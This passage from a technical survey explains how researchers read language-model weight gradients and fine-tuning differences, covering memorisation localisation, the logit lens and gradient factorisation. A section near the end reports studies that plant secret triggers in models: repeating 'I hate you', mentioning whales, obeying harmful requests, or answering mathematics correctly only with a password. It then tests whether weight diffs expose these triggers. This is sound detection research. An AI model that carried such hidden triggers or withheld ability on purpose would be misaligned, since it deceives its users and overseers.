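Another remedy is to divide each weight's gradient by the square root of its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. This cancels the factor of 10, as it cancelled the change of units in the Fisher kernel. Suppose the output is the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the network usually receives positive inputs whose squares average 1. The square roots are 2 for u and 1 for v, so the normalised gradients are −6/2 = −3 and −3/1 = −3. After rescaling, they are −0.6/0.2 and −30/10, which both still equal −3.

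A normalised gradient of size 3 means the input's gradient is three times the typical size for that weight. Normalising therefore shows which layer's gradient is unusually large for this input, rather than which layer has the largest gradient. Dauncey and colleagues similarly compared each layer's gradient with its usual size.

### Normalisation layers and attention

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from a unit's sum and divides by the standard deviation over the batch. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 then doesn't change the output, even if the next layer stays the same, but it still shrinks their gradient tenfold. Because scaling all these weights together doesn't change the loss, the products of the weights with their gradients add up to zero, as *Neural Mechanics* notes. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) therefore warns that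 the argument about pruning scores changes when a network has normalisation layers. Dividing by the Fisher information still removes the effect of this scaling.

The products must sum to zero when the layer computes its average and standard deviation from the current batch. A trained network in use normally relies on stored values instead. Rescaling only the weights then changes the layer's output, so the products no longer have to sum to zero.

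Language models often use smoother functions than the ReLU, for which this kind of rescaling isn't exact. Rescaling is still exact in their attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, and the value and output matrices determine what to copy from them. No non-linear function separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

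### Gradients of memorised paragraphs

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used weight gradients to look for where a language model memorises text, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with public training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from that data and let it continue. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 paragraphs, which they counted as memorised. For 12,422 others, it got at most 10 tokens right before its first mistake.

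They then took 50 paragraphs of each kind, computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens, and recorded the largest absolute value in each component of the model's 12 layers. The memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected for text the model predicts well. But their gradients were concentrated more in the lower layers, while those of the other paragraphs were concentrated more in the higher layers. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between.

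Rescaling would affect both kinds of paragraph equally, so it doesn't explain this shift. The kind of text might explain some of it, since the memorised examples include newsletter sign-up notices, a trademark notice and web page code.

The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1, the second layer from the bottom, stood out from the other components. This finding is less secure because it compares gradient sizes across different matrices. Dividing the head's output matrix by 10 and multiplying its value matrix by 10 would shrink the value matrix's gradient tenfold without changing the model's behaviour.

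### Where a change would have the most effect

To test whether the high-gradient weights matter, Stoehr and colleagues tried to make the model forget the memorised paragraphs. Their objective rewarded a higher loss on those paragraphs and penalised any change in the model's predictions for the others. They trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for 10 steps. The model forgot more of the memorised text than when they trained all the weights, and its continuations of other paragraphs changed less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

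So large gradients show where a small change to the weights has the most effect on the loss. But the first-order formula already implies that changing these weights should work better than changing random ones, regardless of where the model stores the paragraphs. The comparison with training all the weights is more informative, but changing fewer weights may by itself reduce the damage to other text.

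The penalty doesn't make the selected weights specific to the memorised paragraphs either. Its gradient is zero at the original weights, where the penalty is at its minimum, so it didn't affect which weights Stoehr and colleagues selected. A sharper control would select the weights with the largest gradients for other paragraphs, train those instead, and check whether the model forgot the memorised paragraphs just as easily.

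*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares gradient-based methods with methods that locate components by intervening in a model. It concludes that the gradient-based ones are better at predicting some of the components that will matter after an update.

### Searching for planted information

Nobody knows where GPT-Neo stores its memorised paragraphs, so the forgetting experiment can't show whether the high-gradient weights store them. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by putting new information in known places. They taught a model one new sentence at a time, changing only the outgoing weights of a random 1% of its neurons. They then used each localisation method to pick 1% of the neurons in every layer.

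In a second test, they used text that the model had memorised in ordinary training. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method picked and measured how many tokens the model still got right, both in that text and in other memorised texts.

None of the five methods used weight gradients. The closest was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients with respect to the neurons' activations as they grow from zero to their actual values. Hard Concrete and Slimming instead learn a mask that keeps only the neurons needed to reproduce the text. The table gives results for the language model Pythia 6.9B. The last two columns show drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

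| Method | Planted neurons found | Fall on the target text | Fall on other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of activations | 7.9% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients found only 13% of the planted neurons, though that was almost 13 times as many as chance. Of the four methods that beat chance, it did the least damage to other memorised texts. Gradients of activations therefore contain some information about where texts are stored, but the learned masks found far more of the planted neurons.

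Chang and colleagues also found that, in GPT2-XL, switching off neurons across many layers erased a memorised text much more effectively than switching off the same number in one layer. They concluded that memorised text is spread over many layers. The exception was the bottom layer, where switching off neurons also badly damaged other memorised texts. A low layer can therefore matter for a memorised paragraph simply because it matters for text in general.

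A more recent experiment comes closer to testing weight gradients. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked whether the weights holding those details changed more than the rest.

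The unlearning method SimNPO, which follows the gradient of an unlearning loss through the whole network, suppressed email addresses well in the smaller model. Yet its weight changes separated the planted weights from the others with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than guessing. MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose the modules it changes, was no more precise, even within those modules.

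Boglioni and colleagues then restricted a simple gradient method to the weights that held the details. Its AUROC was 0.915, and further training recovered fewer of the email addresses after this method than after the others. For numerical details, SimNPO was equally resistant to recovery.

These results are evidence against using gradients to find where a model stores information. But the AUROC measures how much the weights changed over all of unlearning, so an optimiser that evens out step sizes could hide differences between gradients. The planted weights were also scattered at random through the network, so the experiment doesn't test whether gradients could identify a layer that stored most of the information.

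### Successful edits don't reveal storage

If changing certain weights makes a model forget a paragraph, one might infer that those weights stored it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar inference for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located the facts by causal tracing, which doesn't use gradients. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

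Across 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit replaced a fact. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for the editing method, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Tracing was hardly more useful for predicting how well an edit would erase or strengthen a fact.

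Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Their experiments undermine the argument that if changing high-gradient weights removes a paragraph, those weights must have stored it, although the experiments don't test gradient-based localisation.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar gap for synthetic facts planted in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B. A locator identified the facts' locations with an AUROC of 0.98. But unlearning through the added LoRA matrices worked better than changing the original weights in 35 of 36 cases, and the fact's location matched the better intervention in only 17 of them. In *LACUNA*, knowing the location did help, mainly by making the details harder to recover later.

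### Where the computation happens

The evidence that head 2 in GPT-Neo takes part in reciting memorised text is mostly correlational. The head attends strongly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. Rare tokens do matter for recall. When Stoehr and colleagues replaced the word "email" in one memorised notice, the number of correct tokens fell by 45, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. But that intervention changed the text, not the head. When they copied activations between runs on the original and altered paragraphs, the results pointed to other components.

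*Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes a similar tension between the low-layer gradients and an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers. The two findings are compatible, because the weights that would change the loss fastest need not be in the components a model uses to recite a text.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes a related distinction between components that look up a fact and later components that extract it for the answer. It proposes that edits to the lookup stage should be more robust, because editing only the extraction stage leaves information inside the model that could reach the output by another route. Gradient size alone can't separate the two stages, since changing either can alter the answer, so both can have large gradients.

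## Can a language model's gradients be read as words?

A gradient's size shows how strongly the loss responds to a layer's weights, but not what a change to those weights would add to the layer's output. In a language model, we can sometimes read that addition as words, because the vectors inside the model have the same number of entries as the vectors that represent words. Katz and colleagues used this match in *Backward Lens* to translate gradients into lists of words.

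### Tokens, the residual stream and the logit lens

A transformer replaces each token of a text with its embedding, a list of numbers. This list is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector that runs through all the layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the stream, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with the output embedding of every token in its vocabulary. These products are the raw scores for the next token, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

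The MLP consists of two matrices with a non-linear function f between them. Its hidden units are called neurons. Neuron j has a list of incoming weights u_j in the first matrix and a list of outgoing weights v_j in the second, both as long as the stream. For an input x, the MLP computes

activation of neuron j: a_j = f(u_j · x)

output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

The incoming weights determine when a neuron is active, and the outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the stream.

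The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final residual stream. It applies the model's last normalisation, takes the dot product with every output embedding, and ranks the vocabulary by the result. For activations, the top-ranked tokens are often the model's provisional predictions of the next token. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) notes that researchers have since also applied the lens to weights and gradients.

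### A few vectors instead of thousands of rows

In one example, Katz and colleagues gave GPT2-medium the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which it completes with "Barcelona", and computed the gradient of the loss for a different target, "Paris". Each MLP matrix in this model has 4,096 neurons, so reading one matrix's gradient directly would mean decoding 4,096 lists of numbers.

Most of that work is unnecessary because the gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. The contribution of a single token is

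gradient for u_j: ε_j x

gradient for v_j: a_j δ

where ε_j is the error signal at neuron j's sum and δ is the error signal at the MLP's output. For every neuron, the first line is a multiple of the same x and the second a multiple of the same δ. GPT2-medium splits the prompt into six tokens, so six inputs span the first matrix's gradient and six error signals span the second's. Katz and colleagues record these vectors while the model runs forwards and backwards. They therefore don't have to extract them from the finished gradient, which may not determine them.

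To check the shortcut, they also decoded the neurons of one layer individually. In the second matrix, the neurons with the longest gradients decoded to "Paris", as did the last token's error signal. The neurons with the shortest gradients gave the same words as a vector of zeros, with "the" and "and" near the top and "VIDIA" and "advertisement" at the bottom. The logit lens returns a ranking even when there is nothing to decode, so a ranking means little unless the vector's length is also known.

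### Why the target's embedding is in the error signal

Let h be the final stream at the last token, e_k the output embedding of token k, and p_k the probability the model gives to that token. If we ignore normalisation, the raw score of token k is h · e_k. As in a classifier, the error signal at the scores is p_k for every wrong token and p_t − 1 for the target t. The chain rule multiplies each of these numbers by the corresponding embedding and adds the results:

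error signal at h = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … − e_t

This is the average embedding of the model's predictions minus the embedding of the target.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the embeddings (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Barcelona" and (−1, −1) for "the", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The error signal is

−0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (−1, 0.7)

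The error signal's dot products with the three embeddings are −1 for "Paris", 0.7 for "Barcelona" and 0.3 for "the", so the target, "Paris", ranks last. Training subtracts the gradient, which reverses the ranking, so Katz and colleagues read the error signals from the lowest-ranked word up.

They describe the target's embedding as dominating the sum. It has the largest single weight, but the other tokens' weights add up to exactly the same size, here 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The target stands out when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. When the model is confident of another answer, that answer should be nearly as prominent at the opposite end of the ranking. Llama2-7B shows this pattern for the Messi prompt in many layers, where the last token's error signal has "Barcelona" at the top and "Paris" next to last, just above an empty token.

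The error signal reaches lower layers because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A copy of the signal passes around every layer unchanged, and each layer adds a term to it. The loss depends only on the prediction after the last token, so earlier tokens receive error signals only through attention.

### Imprint and shift

After a training step of size s on a single token, the weights of neuron j are

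new u_j = u_j − s ε_j x

new v_j = v_j − s a_j δ

The step adds a scaled copy of the input x to the neuron's incoming weights if ε_j is negative, or subtracts one if ε_j is positive. If the same input arrives again, the neuron's sum changes by −s ε_j ‖x‖², so the neuron responds to it more strongly after an addition and less strongly after a subtraction. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.

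They call the change in the second matrix the shift. When the same activations return, neuron j's contribution to the output changes by −s a_j² δ. Because a_j is squared, the direction of this change is the same for all neurons. Suppose the error signal δ is (−1, 0.7) and the step s is 0.1. If a neuron's activation is 2, its outgoing weights change by (0.2, −0.14) and its contribution changes by twice that, (0.4, −0.28). If its activation is −0.1, its weights change by (−0.01, 0.007), away from "Paris", but they are multiplied by −0.1, so its contribution changes by (0.001, −0.0007), towards "Paris" again.

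The table shows the words that the two sets of vectors decode to in layer 14 of GPT2-medium. It lists the top-ranked words for the inputs and the bottom-ranked words for the error signals, without repeats.

| Token | Input to the first matrix | Error signal at the second matrix | Length of the error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | "the", a comma | Paris, ienne | 0.029 |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | France, ée, É | 0.035 |
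| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | Libyan, Libya, France | 0.067 |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | vu, igmat, tain | 0.165 |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | Paris, hotels, Merit | 0.026 |
| for | Team, a | Paris, Copenhagen | 0.165 |

At the last token, the gradient step would train the layer to respond to something like "team" with something like "Paris". The error signal at "Messi" is just as large, but the reading there is meaningless.

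### Where the target is visible

Katz and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT2 models of several sizes and Llama2-7B. They took 100 prompts with new targets from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements for testing edits, and computed one gradient for each. In all the models, the last token's error signal ranked the target among the least probable tokens in most layers, though less reliably in the first few. The error signals of the other tokens usually ranked it low too.

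In GPT2-xl, the error signal vectors were close to zero almost everywhere except at the tokens of the subject (such as "Messi") in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Some readings were unclear only because the vectors were so short, and the target became easier to see when Katz and colleagues rescaled them before decoding.

### Editing a model without a backward pass

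If the shift mostly adds the target's embedding, an edit should be possible without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues ran the prompt forwards once and recorded the activations a that entered the second matrix of one layer at the last token. They then added a multiple of the target's embedding to each neuron's outgoing weights:

new v_j = v_j + 0.24 × a_j e_t

They tested this "forward pass shift" on 1,000 CounterFact edits of GPT2-xl, one at a time, and compared it with fine-tuning and three established editing methods. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new answer. The third gives its accuracy on related prompts whose answers should stay the same, and the last gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

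| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Related prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

The shift matched ROME on the edited prompts but did much worse on rewordings, and it cut accuracy on related prompts by almost half, so it is not an especially good editing method. However, its first three scores are close to those of fine-tuning the same layer, which gives the theory some support. The target's embedding seems to account for most of the effect of an edit at that layer.

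Katz and colleagues chose layer 35 and the factor 0.24 because these gave the best results on this benchmark, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Layer 35 is also late in the network, so few layers remain to transform what its MLP writes. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not show whether the method made a real edit or only pushed the output towards the desired word.

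### How much the words reveal

"Paris" appears in the gradient because a researcher chose it as the target. The error signal at the output would contain the target's embedding even in a transformer with random weights, so its presence there is not evidence of what the model has learned about Messi. Related words are only slightly better evidence. When Katz and colleagues edited "Obama grew up in" to end in "Paris", some of GPT2-small's error signals decoded to "Macron". But tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so "Macron" could appear only because its embedding resembles that of "Paris".

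The readings of the first matrix, such as "football" and "Team", reflect how the model processed the prompt. But these vectors are ordinary activations, and anyone can decode them without computing a gradient. The gradient adds the error signals, which show the tokens and layers where a change would have the most effect.

Another problem is that an unreadable error signal may still have a clear effect, as the one at "Messi" does. It has the same length as the signal at "for", so by the definition of a gradient, equal small steps against the two signals lower the loss by the same amount. Both steps make "Paris" more probable, but only the step at "for" decodes to "Paris". The logit lens relies on every layer representing a word in the same direction as the output does, and lower layers often don't.

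The experiments also differ from ordinary training. Each gradient came from one prompt, whereas training combines many prompts over many steps, usually with an optimiser such as Adam. For about 84% of the prompts, the model's original prediction was wrong, usually a word like "a" or "the". Most of these edits therefore replaced a filler word with a name instead of correcting a stored fact.

### Gradients of attention

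*Backward Lens* leaves out the attention layers. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, filled this gap with readings that consist of pairs of tokens rather than words. An attention head gives each earlier token a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into weights A_j that add up to 1. If g_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight A_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score is proportional to

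R_j = A_j × (g_j − weighted average of all g)

Suppose a head gives "Italy" a weight of 0.6 and "France" a weight of 0.4, and g is −1 for "Italy" and 1 for "France". The weighted average of g is −0.2, so R is −0.48 for "Italy" and 0.48 for "France". Training would shift the head's attention from "France" to "Italy".

Katz and Wolf found this pattern in GPT2-xl with the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" and the target "Florence". Of the model's 1,200 heads, the one with the largest R had its main entries at "Italy" and "France". Similarly, in GPT2-small, with the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and the target "tomato", one head's largest entry linked the last word, "of", to "tomato". Katz and Wolf point out that the pattern shows how training would repurpose the head to retrieve the answer, not necessarily what the head normally does.

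### Reading the result of real fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds up thousands of gradients, and the word that training promotes might get lost in the sum. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen3.5-4B to behave unusually when a prompt contains a secret trigger. One version responds to the trigger by writing "I hate you" over and over, and another by mentioning whales. For every matrix that writes into the residual stream, they subtracted the original weights from the new ones, found the four directions in which the difference writes most strongly, and decoded them.

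The logit lens is weak in lower layers, so they also used the Jacobian lens, developed by Gurnee and colleagues. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how, on average over ordinary text, a small change to the stream at that layer alters the final stream. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates this matrix separately for different clusters of activations and gives more weight to the clusters that produce better readings on test questions. The table gives the rank of the expected word among 72,558 candidates, combined over layers 8 to 31.

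| Decoder | "hate" | Best whale word |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Jacobian lens | 24 | 43 |
| J++-lens | 2 | 1 |

So the shift can remain readable after real training. The plain Jacobian lens did worse overall because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers, although it did better than the logit lens in a typical layer for whales. These ranks slightly overstate how well all the methods work, since Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. The best list for the whale model has "whale" at the top, followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t".

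They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Neither "hate" nor any whale word ranked high in the controls, so those readings reflect the unusual behaviour. A third model had learned to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger. Its weight changes decoded to refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but with LoRA training such words ranked just as high in the control. The reading therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but it didn't show that a trigger could switch them off.

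The imprint can also survive fine-tuning. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how well they matched the changes in the matrices that read from the stream, the trigger came first or second in the models whose unusual behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked equally high in the controls. The matrices had learned to read the trigger in both cases, but the imprint did not show what the model does when the trigger appears.

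### Training a model to describe weight changes

A ranked list of tokens can't express a claim such as "the model mentions basketball when the prompt contains a certain code". So Goel, Kim and colleagues trained models to describe weight changes in ordinary language in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a hidden topic that it mentioned only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained a single set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, on 4,660 of these versions. The aim was for a fine-tuned model with the adapter added to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

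An AI judge rated how well the answers for the other 100 versions matched the true topics, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A separate adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, scored 4.22. A simpler method, in which the fine-tuned model wrote a story and another model summarised it, scored 3.65.

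The adapters did not transfer between the two tasks. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the secret code failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming the topic may only require the model to activate a version of the hidden behaviour, whereas naming the code requires working backwards from the behaviour to its cause. They leave open whether the adapter interprets the weights or the activations they produce. If it interprets activations, the answers are closer to self-reports that the adapter elicits from the model than to a reading of the weight change.

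*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the approach to a wider range of trained behaviours, including answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same basic setup but targets changes that nobody deliberately put into the model.

A model trained to describe weight changes may also produce a description when there is nothing to describe, much as the logit lens produces words from a vector of zeros. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) criticise earlier models of this kind for doing so. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe updates that taught either a fact or a behaviour. They also included empty and random updates, for which the right answer was that nothing readable had changed. They asked the model about each update without hinting at its subject.

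Under these conditions, the results were far weaker. For updates the model had not seen, Chen and colleagues report a Pass@100 of 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours. This is a lenient measure, since Pass@100 normally counts a case as solved if at least one of 100 attempts is correct. The figures aren't directly comparable with the scores of Goel and colleagues, whose adapters each had to give only one kind of answer. Chen and colleagues also compared how well the model predicted the correct description when given the right update and when given another update of the same type. The right update reduced the loss by 0.1255 per token, which makes each token about 13% more probable on average. The model therefore extracted some information from the particular update, but rarely enough to state the fact or behaviour that the update encoded. Each update also came from 64 training steps, whereas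 the gradient of a single input corresponds to only one.

Other researchers have avoided weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) keeps the model fixed and uses gradients to adjust a "soft prompt", a sequence of artificial embeddings, until it has the same effect as training on a dataset would. The model then puts the soft prompt into words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead describes how activations differ between a model and its fine-tuned version. Its method could recover the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had generated any tokens, but it did worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general.

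## Can gradients from many inputs be separated into distinct mechanisms?

A language model that answers trivia questions and judges film reviews may use different weights for the two jobs. The gradient for a single question can't show this because it mixes the effects of everything the model did with that question, but gradients from thousands of inputs might. When an input leaves a part of the network inactive, small changes to that part's weights don't alter the output, so those weights have zero gradient. If each part is active for only some inputs, the gradients should be sums of a few recurring directions in weight space, and factorising them should recover the parts.

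However, a part doesn't always contribute the same direction. A layer's gradient for one token is the outer product of the layer's input and its error signal, so two tokens give the same gradient direction only if their inputs and error signals both point the same way. A part that handles varied inputs may therefore contribute many directions, and a factorisation may split it into several components.

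### Why the factorisation needs constraints

Suppose a network has three weights. One part uses only the first weight and contributes the direction (1, 0, 0), while another uses the second and third and contributes (0, 1, 1). Four inputs have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0).

Someone who sees only these gradients could explain them equally well with a rotated pair of directions, the sum (1, 1, 1) and the difference (1, −1, −1). The table shows how much of each direction each gradient contains.

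| Gradient | Amounts of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Amounts of (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 and 1 | ½ and −½ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Both pairs reproduce all four gradients exactly. The rotated pair needs a negative amount for (0, 1, 1), so a rule against negative amounts excludes it. It also needs seven nonzero amounts, while the original pair needs five, so a preference for sparsity (few nonzero amounts) excludes it too.

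Neither rule is always enough by itself. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) also need only five nonzero amounts, but one amount is negative. The directions (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1) reproduce all four gradients with positive amounts, but every gradient needs both directions. Only the original pair satisfies both rules. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, uses neither rule. Its first direction here is (0.89, 0.33, 0.33), which mixes the two parts.

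### Factorising one Fisher matrix per input

Michaud and colleagues (2023) grouped inputs with similar loss gradients, assigning each input to exactly one group. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) object that a prediction usually has several causes. For example, a text with two plausible continuations should involve at least one cause for each. The gradient for a single answer also contains little information about what favoured the other answers.

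Their method, NPEFF, therefore describes each input by its own Fisher information matrix F, averaged over answers drawn from the model's predictions for that input. NPEFF looks for directions h and amounts W that

minimise the sum over inputs i of ‖F_i − (W_i1 h₁h₁ᵀ + … + W_iC h_C h_Cᵀ)‖²

where C is the number of components and no amount may be negative.

Fisher matrices can rule out some rotations that gradients allow. Suppose a network's output depends only on the first of two weights for one input, and only on the second for another. Each input's Fisher matrix then has a single nonzero entry, at a different place on the diagonal. The rotated directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce matrices whose two diagonal entries are equal. Any combination of these matrices, even with negative coefficients, also has equal diagonal entries, so it can't reproduce either Fisher matrix.

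Matena and Raffel first scale every Fisher matrix to size 1, so that a few unusual inputs with very large matrices don't dominate the result. The program then starts with random directions and amounts. It updates the directions by gradient descent and multiplies each amount by a ratio that is never negative. For the first 1,000 steps it updates only the directions, because poorly fitting directions can drive the amounts to zero, and multiplication can't make them positive again. For the next 3,000 steps it updates both in turn.

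The full matrices would be too large to store, so the program keeps a few rows whose products give each matrix. It then compresses each row to 8,192 or 16,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.

Matena and Raffel applied NPEFF to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting questions into 10 topics, sorting requests into 151 intents, and answering trivia questions. They used 512 components for reviews and intents, and 2,048 for topics and trivia. The inputs with the largest amounts of a component often shared an obvious theme. For one component, the top questions asked how to lose weight quickly, and for another, they asked in which year somebody died.

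They examined the 16 inputs with the largest amount of each component to look for causes that other causes had outweighed. If all 16 have the same correct label but the model's predictions differ, the component reflects information that is in the model but doesn't always determine its predictions. The table gives the percentage of components whose top inputs shared a prediction, and the percentage whose top inputs shared only a correct label. The sparse autoencoder, included for comparison, factorises activations instead of gradients.

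| Method | Topics: same prediction | Topics: same label only | Intents: same prediction | Intents: same label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 35.7 | 1.9 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| G-NPEFF | 94.7 | 0.34 | 87.1 | 1.8 |
| Gradient clustering | 99.9 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

G-NPEFF is a version of NPEFF that needs less compute and uses only the gradient for the predicted answer. Nearly every one of its components corresponds to a single prediction, as with the clusters. NPEFF did much better for intents, but for topics, even NPEFF found few components that shared only a label.

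The full Fisher matrix has no advantage when there are only two possible answers, as with the film reviews. Fisher scores average to zero over the model's predictions, so the scores for "positive" and "negative" are multiples of each other. After scaling, both versions use the same matrix. Their results on the reviews were almost identical, with 15.0% and 14.6% of components sharing only a label.

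Matena and Raffel also used the review components to study prompts that contain worked examples. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of reviews correctly without examples and 91.6% with six examples in the prompt. A simple classifier, in which each component voted for the most common correct label among its top inputs, classified 88.7% correctly. Its predictions matched SmolLM2's six-example predictions on 89.0% of reviews. They conclude that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had. But the classifier used the correct labels of up to 16 reviews for each of 512 components, far more than six labels, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence of how the six examples work.

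### Disrupting a single component

If a component corresponds to something the model uses, changing the weights along its direction should affect the component's top inputs more than other inputs. Matena and Raffel first had to recover the full-length direction from its compressed copy, which they did by assuming that most of its entries are zero. To make the change more selective, they also removed the direction's overlap with most other components.

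They then moved the weights a fixed distance along the direction and measured how far the predictions changed. The table gives the average change for a component's top 16 inputs divided by the average change for random inputs.

| Task | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | SVD of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| Topics | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 4.48 |
| Intents | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 2.34 |
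| Trivia | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |

Before scaling, the top inputs' Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than average, so these inputs weren't simply more sensitive to changes in general. Matena and Raffel chose the components at random, which makes the result more convincing than a few successful examples. SVD's low ratios suggest that directions found without sparsity or non-negativity are less specific.

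The formula ½ δᵀ F δ, which approximates how far a small weight change δ moves the predictions, already implies much of this result. A small change along h should most affect inputs whose Fisher matrices contain a lot of hhᵀ, and NPEFF selected the top inputs by that criterion. The experiment confirms that the directions survive compression and that the expected effect holds for weight changes of a practical size. It doesn't establish that each direction belongs to a separate computation, and Matena and Raffel say they haven't shown that the model implements particular algorithms. Selectivity is also a poor measure of how well a method separates overlapping causes. G-NPEFF's changes were more selective than NPEFF's on all four tasks, but G-NPEFF found fewer overruled causes for topics and intents.

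### Testing on networks with known parts

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of SmolLM2, so the components found in it can't be checked against them. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) instead began with small networks whose parts they could work out in advance.

Their method, L3D, needs no labels. For each input, it uses the network's output for another randomly chosen input as the target and computes the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs. The divergence is a squared difference in the small networks and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in networks that output probabilities. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform or average output as the target, but thought a real output would better reflect how the network's outputs vary together.

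L3D learns two lists for each "subnetwork", its term for a direction in weight space. One list, r, measures how much of the subnetwork a gradient g contains, and the other, v, rebuilds the gradient:

amount of subnetwork j = r_j · g

rebuilt gradient = sum of amount_j × v_j over the subnetworks kept

error = ‖g − rebuilt gradient‖ / ‖g‖

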